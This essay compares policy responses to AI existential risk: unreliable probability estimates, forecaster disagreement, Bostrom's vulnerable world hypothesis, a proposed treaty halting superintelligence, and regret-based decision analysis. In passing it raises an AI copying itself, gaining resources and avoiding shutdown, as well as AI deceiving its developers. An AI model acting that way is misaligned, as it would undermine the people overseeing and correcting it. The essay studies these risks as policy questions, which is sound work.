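In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a good enough estimate of the probability of human extinction for a government to choose between resilience and restraint by multiplying that probability by the harm extinction would cause. They know of only three ways to justify such an estimate to a sceptic.

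An insurer estimates risk from a reference class, a set of similar past events such as accidents among drivers in the same city. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for human extinction caused by AI. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use a theory to extrapolate from them to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government.

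That leaves personal judgement, which others might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record shows very little about how well someone forecasts rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher under a common scoring rule.

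That figure assumes the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out. On questions about events less likely than 1%, the better forecaster would gain an average of about 0.0025 points a question, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the number needed would be roughly

(1.645 × 0.05 ÷ 0.0025)² ≈ 1,100.

Exaggeration of small risks is therefore hard to detect, though the essay goes too far in calling it "empirically undetectable". The reference class is a bigger obstacle, because a good record of forecasting a thousand unlikely election outcomes would not show that someone can forecast extinction.

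Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that make sense for a wide range of risk estimates, and should not restrict AI development. A reader pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can say that restrictions are likely to increase it.

### Twenty per cent and 0.12 per cent

In a 2023 experiment reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether informed people could reach a shared estimate through debate. They brought together 11 experts concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and asked for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which either the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

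The participants read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, so the groups still differed by a factor of about 170. They also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might narrow the disagreement. One of the best was whether testers would find an AI able to copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown, but knowing the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

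This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that argument alone won't produce a probability everyone can accept. But the organizers chose people because they disagreed, so the gap is not typical of experts. The two groups agreed about a good deal. Both thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a wider set of disasters within the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population. They differed most about speed. The concerned group expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

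People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can also agree on some policies. In an earlier tournament with 169 forecasters, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Hadshar reports that both groups still gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity. A little more research is worth its cost at either probability, but a worldwide halt is not.

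### Defences that help in many futures

Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience as their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define resilience as acting before a harm occurs to limit the damage it does. They recommend early warning systems, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and support for the free press. They call these "no regret" policies because the measures would help however AI turned out.

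Their main precedent is computer security. The internet let worms spread from machine to machine, and for a time teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites. Companies responded with better browsers, automatic testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. Automated tools became far better than unaided experts at finding flaws, and defenders used them too. The equivalent in biology would be to screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would hinder an attacker whether or not AI had helped.

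Not every policy on their list is "no regret". They also favour releasing powerful models openly so that defenders everywhere can use them, but admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. However, nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so it may be too late to change course on open release.

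### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. He asks what would happen if the urn also contained a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point provide capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

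- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

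Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

His best-known example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people. Secrecy would fail because others would rediscover the method, nobody could remove all the glass and metal, and the threat of punishment would not deter people who were willing to die. His other examples do not depend on a madman. A weapon might reward whichever state struck first, or millions of people might each do a little damage for profit. A technology could also have a hidden flaw.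 Physicists expected the 1954 hydrogen bomb test at Bikini to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. If physicists had been equally wrong in concluding that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere, everyone would have died.

Ordinary resilience could fail in such cases because attack may be much easier than defence, and because a partial defence may not be enough. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut this kind of risk by only 5–10%. Nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or thousands to devastate civilization. If the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of three powers of ten, measured on a logarithmic scale, halving the attackers lowers the risk by

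log₁₀ 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 10%.

With a range of six powers of ten, the reduction is 5%. A defence that stopped half of all attacks would do no better. But by the same calculation, one that stopped 99% would remove two-thirds of the risk in the first case, so very good defences could still matter a great deal.

Bostrom does not recommend stopping all invention, which he calls "exceedingly unpromising" and so harmful that it would itself be a catastrophe. He would slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. He concedes that this makes no sense if the colour of every ball in the urn is a complete surprise, so he supposes that the balls also have textures that give some clue to their colour. For a general defence against black balls, he thinks the world would need extremely effective surveillance and much stronger global governance. He does not say whether that would be worth the danger of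 tyranny.

### The case for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think we can already identify one dangerous invention. They consider it easy to predict that superintelligence would cause human extinction, so they want a worldwide ban on building it.

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) explains why he doesn't expect people to recover from a mistake. NASA built its Viking 1 lander so that engineers could correct its software by radio after it reached Mars. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the instructions for pointing the antenna, and the lander could receive no more corrections. He also cites the Maginot Line, the French fortifications against Germany. France applied lessons from the First World War in building them, but had no second attempt in 1940.

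These examples show that a means of recovery can fail, but not how often. Having only one attempt doesn't make failure likely, since the German invasion was a single attempt and it succeeded. Critics of Yudkowsky's view stress that developers can learn from the failures of weaker AI systems. He accepts that they can learn something, but doubts that those lessons will be enough to handle a system that could prevent them from trying again.

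In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, the institute Soares runs, turn the demand into a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect how their owners used them. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. People could go on using existing AI, but the halt might last for decades.

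The lower limit leaves room for small models, but the upper one is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as it allows. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify such measures, because nuclear regulators guard against far less likely and far smaller disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor would question the basis for the 10% figure. Reactor designers can estimate risk by testing parts and studying past accidents, so the comparison is useful for deciding how much risk to tolerate, but not for estimating the risk from AI.

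### Comparing plans by regret

Robust decision making, a method RAND Corporation researchers developed around 2000, suits choices where people cannot agree on probabilities. Analysts test each plan in many possible futures, look for those in which it does badly, and try to improve it. They can compare plans by regret, the difference between how well a plan does in a given future and how well the best plan for that future would have done. They then prefer the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

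The figures below are invented. They are costs in arbitrary units, with the regret in brackets.

| Plan | AI proves manageable | Damaging invention, time to recover | Ruinous invention, no time to recover | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience alone | 5 (0) | 20 (0) | 90 (20) | 20 |
| Slow down and build defences | 30 (25) | 35 (15) | 80 (10) | 25 |
| Halt development | 70 (65) | 70 (50) | 70 (0) | 65 |

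In the last future, for example, a halt is the best plan, with a loss of 70. Resilience alone has a loss of 90, so its regret is 90 − 70 = 20. This is its largest regret in any of the futures, and resilience alone ranks first overall. A halt ranks last because it gives up so much if AI turns out to be manageable.

Now suppose that only one number in the table changes, and resilience alone leads to a loss of 900 in the last future instead of 90. Its worst regret becomes 830, which puts it last, and slowing down comes first with 25. If slowing down also failed to prevent ruin and led to a loss of 800, its worst regret would be 730, and a halt would come first.

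This method avoids the dispute between 20% and 0.12%, which would otherwise decide the matter. Consider only resilience and a halt, with the cost of 900, and suppose that AI proves manageable unless the ruinous invention comes. The plans have the same average cost when the probability of ruin, p, satisfies

5 × (1 − p) + 900 × p = 70, or p ≈ 7.3%.

The concerned group would choose a halt and the sceptics would choose resilience. Comparing regret leads both groups to the same choice, but only if they accept the same table. A sceptic may see no reason to include the last column, a future with a 0.12% chance, and without it resilience alone has no regret. But if analysts include every disaster anyone can imagine, the most extreme one will determine the choice. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about arguments that treat extinction as almost infinitely bad. They compare these to Pascal's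 wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God.

### Whether there will be time to recover

People have recovered from past computer security attacks, but they had time to do so because the attacks left almost everyone alive and most institutions working. That history is much weaker evidence about a disaster that kills the people who would make the repairs. Bostrom adds that the time between discovering a danger and needing a defence could be hours or days. It could even be negative, if the defence had to be ready before anyone understood the danger.

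Narayanan and Kapoor have two replies. The first is that many defences can be put in place beforehand. Someone who wants to start a pandemic still has to obtain materials, use specialized equipment and acquire practical skill, and governments can make each of these steps harder now. Cleaner air, which Vitalik Buterin has proposed, is another defence that can be prepared in advance.

Their other reply concerns AI that pursues its own aims. They call this risk speculative, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. They expect people to trust a system with important tasks only after it has done well on minor ones, which would rule out a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly. They treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can study by examining a model's internal workings and by using other AI to detect it.

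This second reply depends on people continuing to check. The expectation of enough time rests partly on the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 team, disputes that claim. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring also give reason not to assume that companies will check carefully.

Resilience also needs capable institutions. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the American government is not known for doing this well. They think officials find restrictions tempting partly because a president can impose them alone.

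### Whether anyone could enforce a halt

A halt has to work almost everywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without making others join, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that some governments might refuse, and answers that the ban would need strict monitoring and enforcement. Treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons provide some precedent for this.

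Kapoor and Narayanan think the nuclear precedent is misleading. Bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Many people know how to build AI, and other developers can match the leading companies' new abilities within months. They also recall that the American government once put export controls on encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. The government later had to drop most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

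Scher and colleagues reply that AI does have a physical bottleneck, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips that only a few companies can make. This answer holds as long as training needs that many chips. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, then after four years developers would need 3⁴ = 81 times fewer operations for the same result. A current limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²² to be equally strict. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research, but ideas are harder for inspectors to find than a warehouse full of chips. The hardest case would be Steven Byrnes's missing algorithm, if it exists and needs as little computing power as he expects. Scher and colleagues say that new methods could make the agreement less effective.

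If a secret project broke the halt in the table's last future, the world would suffer losses from both the halt (70) and the disaster (900). The total of 970 is worse than the result of resilience alone. A halt lasting decades would also have to survive changes of government and perhaps an institutional collapse like the Soviet Union's, which would leave inspectors without a government to deal with.

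Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI, ending America's lead, exposing some secrets to inspectors and creating some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They think a race to superintelligence would be worse in all the ways that matter most, including the risk of authoritarian rule. They also say that the political will does not exist yet, and propose introducing the agreement in stages so that governments have something ready if they change their minds. In June 2026 the American government showed that it could make an American company withdraw a model immediately, but inspecting a rival's data centres would be much harder.

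The two sides come closest to agreeing on short delays. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could help if it gave defenders more time to prepare. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise suggests that countries could use a slowdown to solve technical safety problems and build resilience. But a delay of a few months helps only if someone uses it, and in May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan's example of federal effort was a letter from members of Congress asking for better coordination against cyberattacks.
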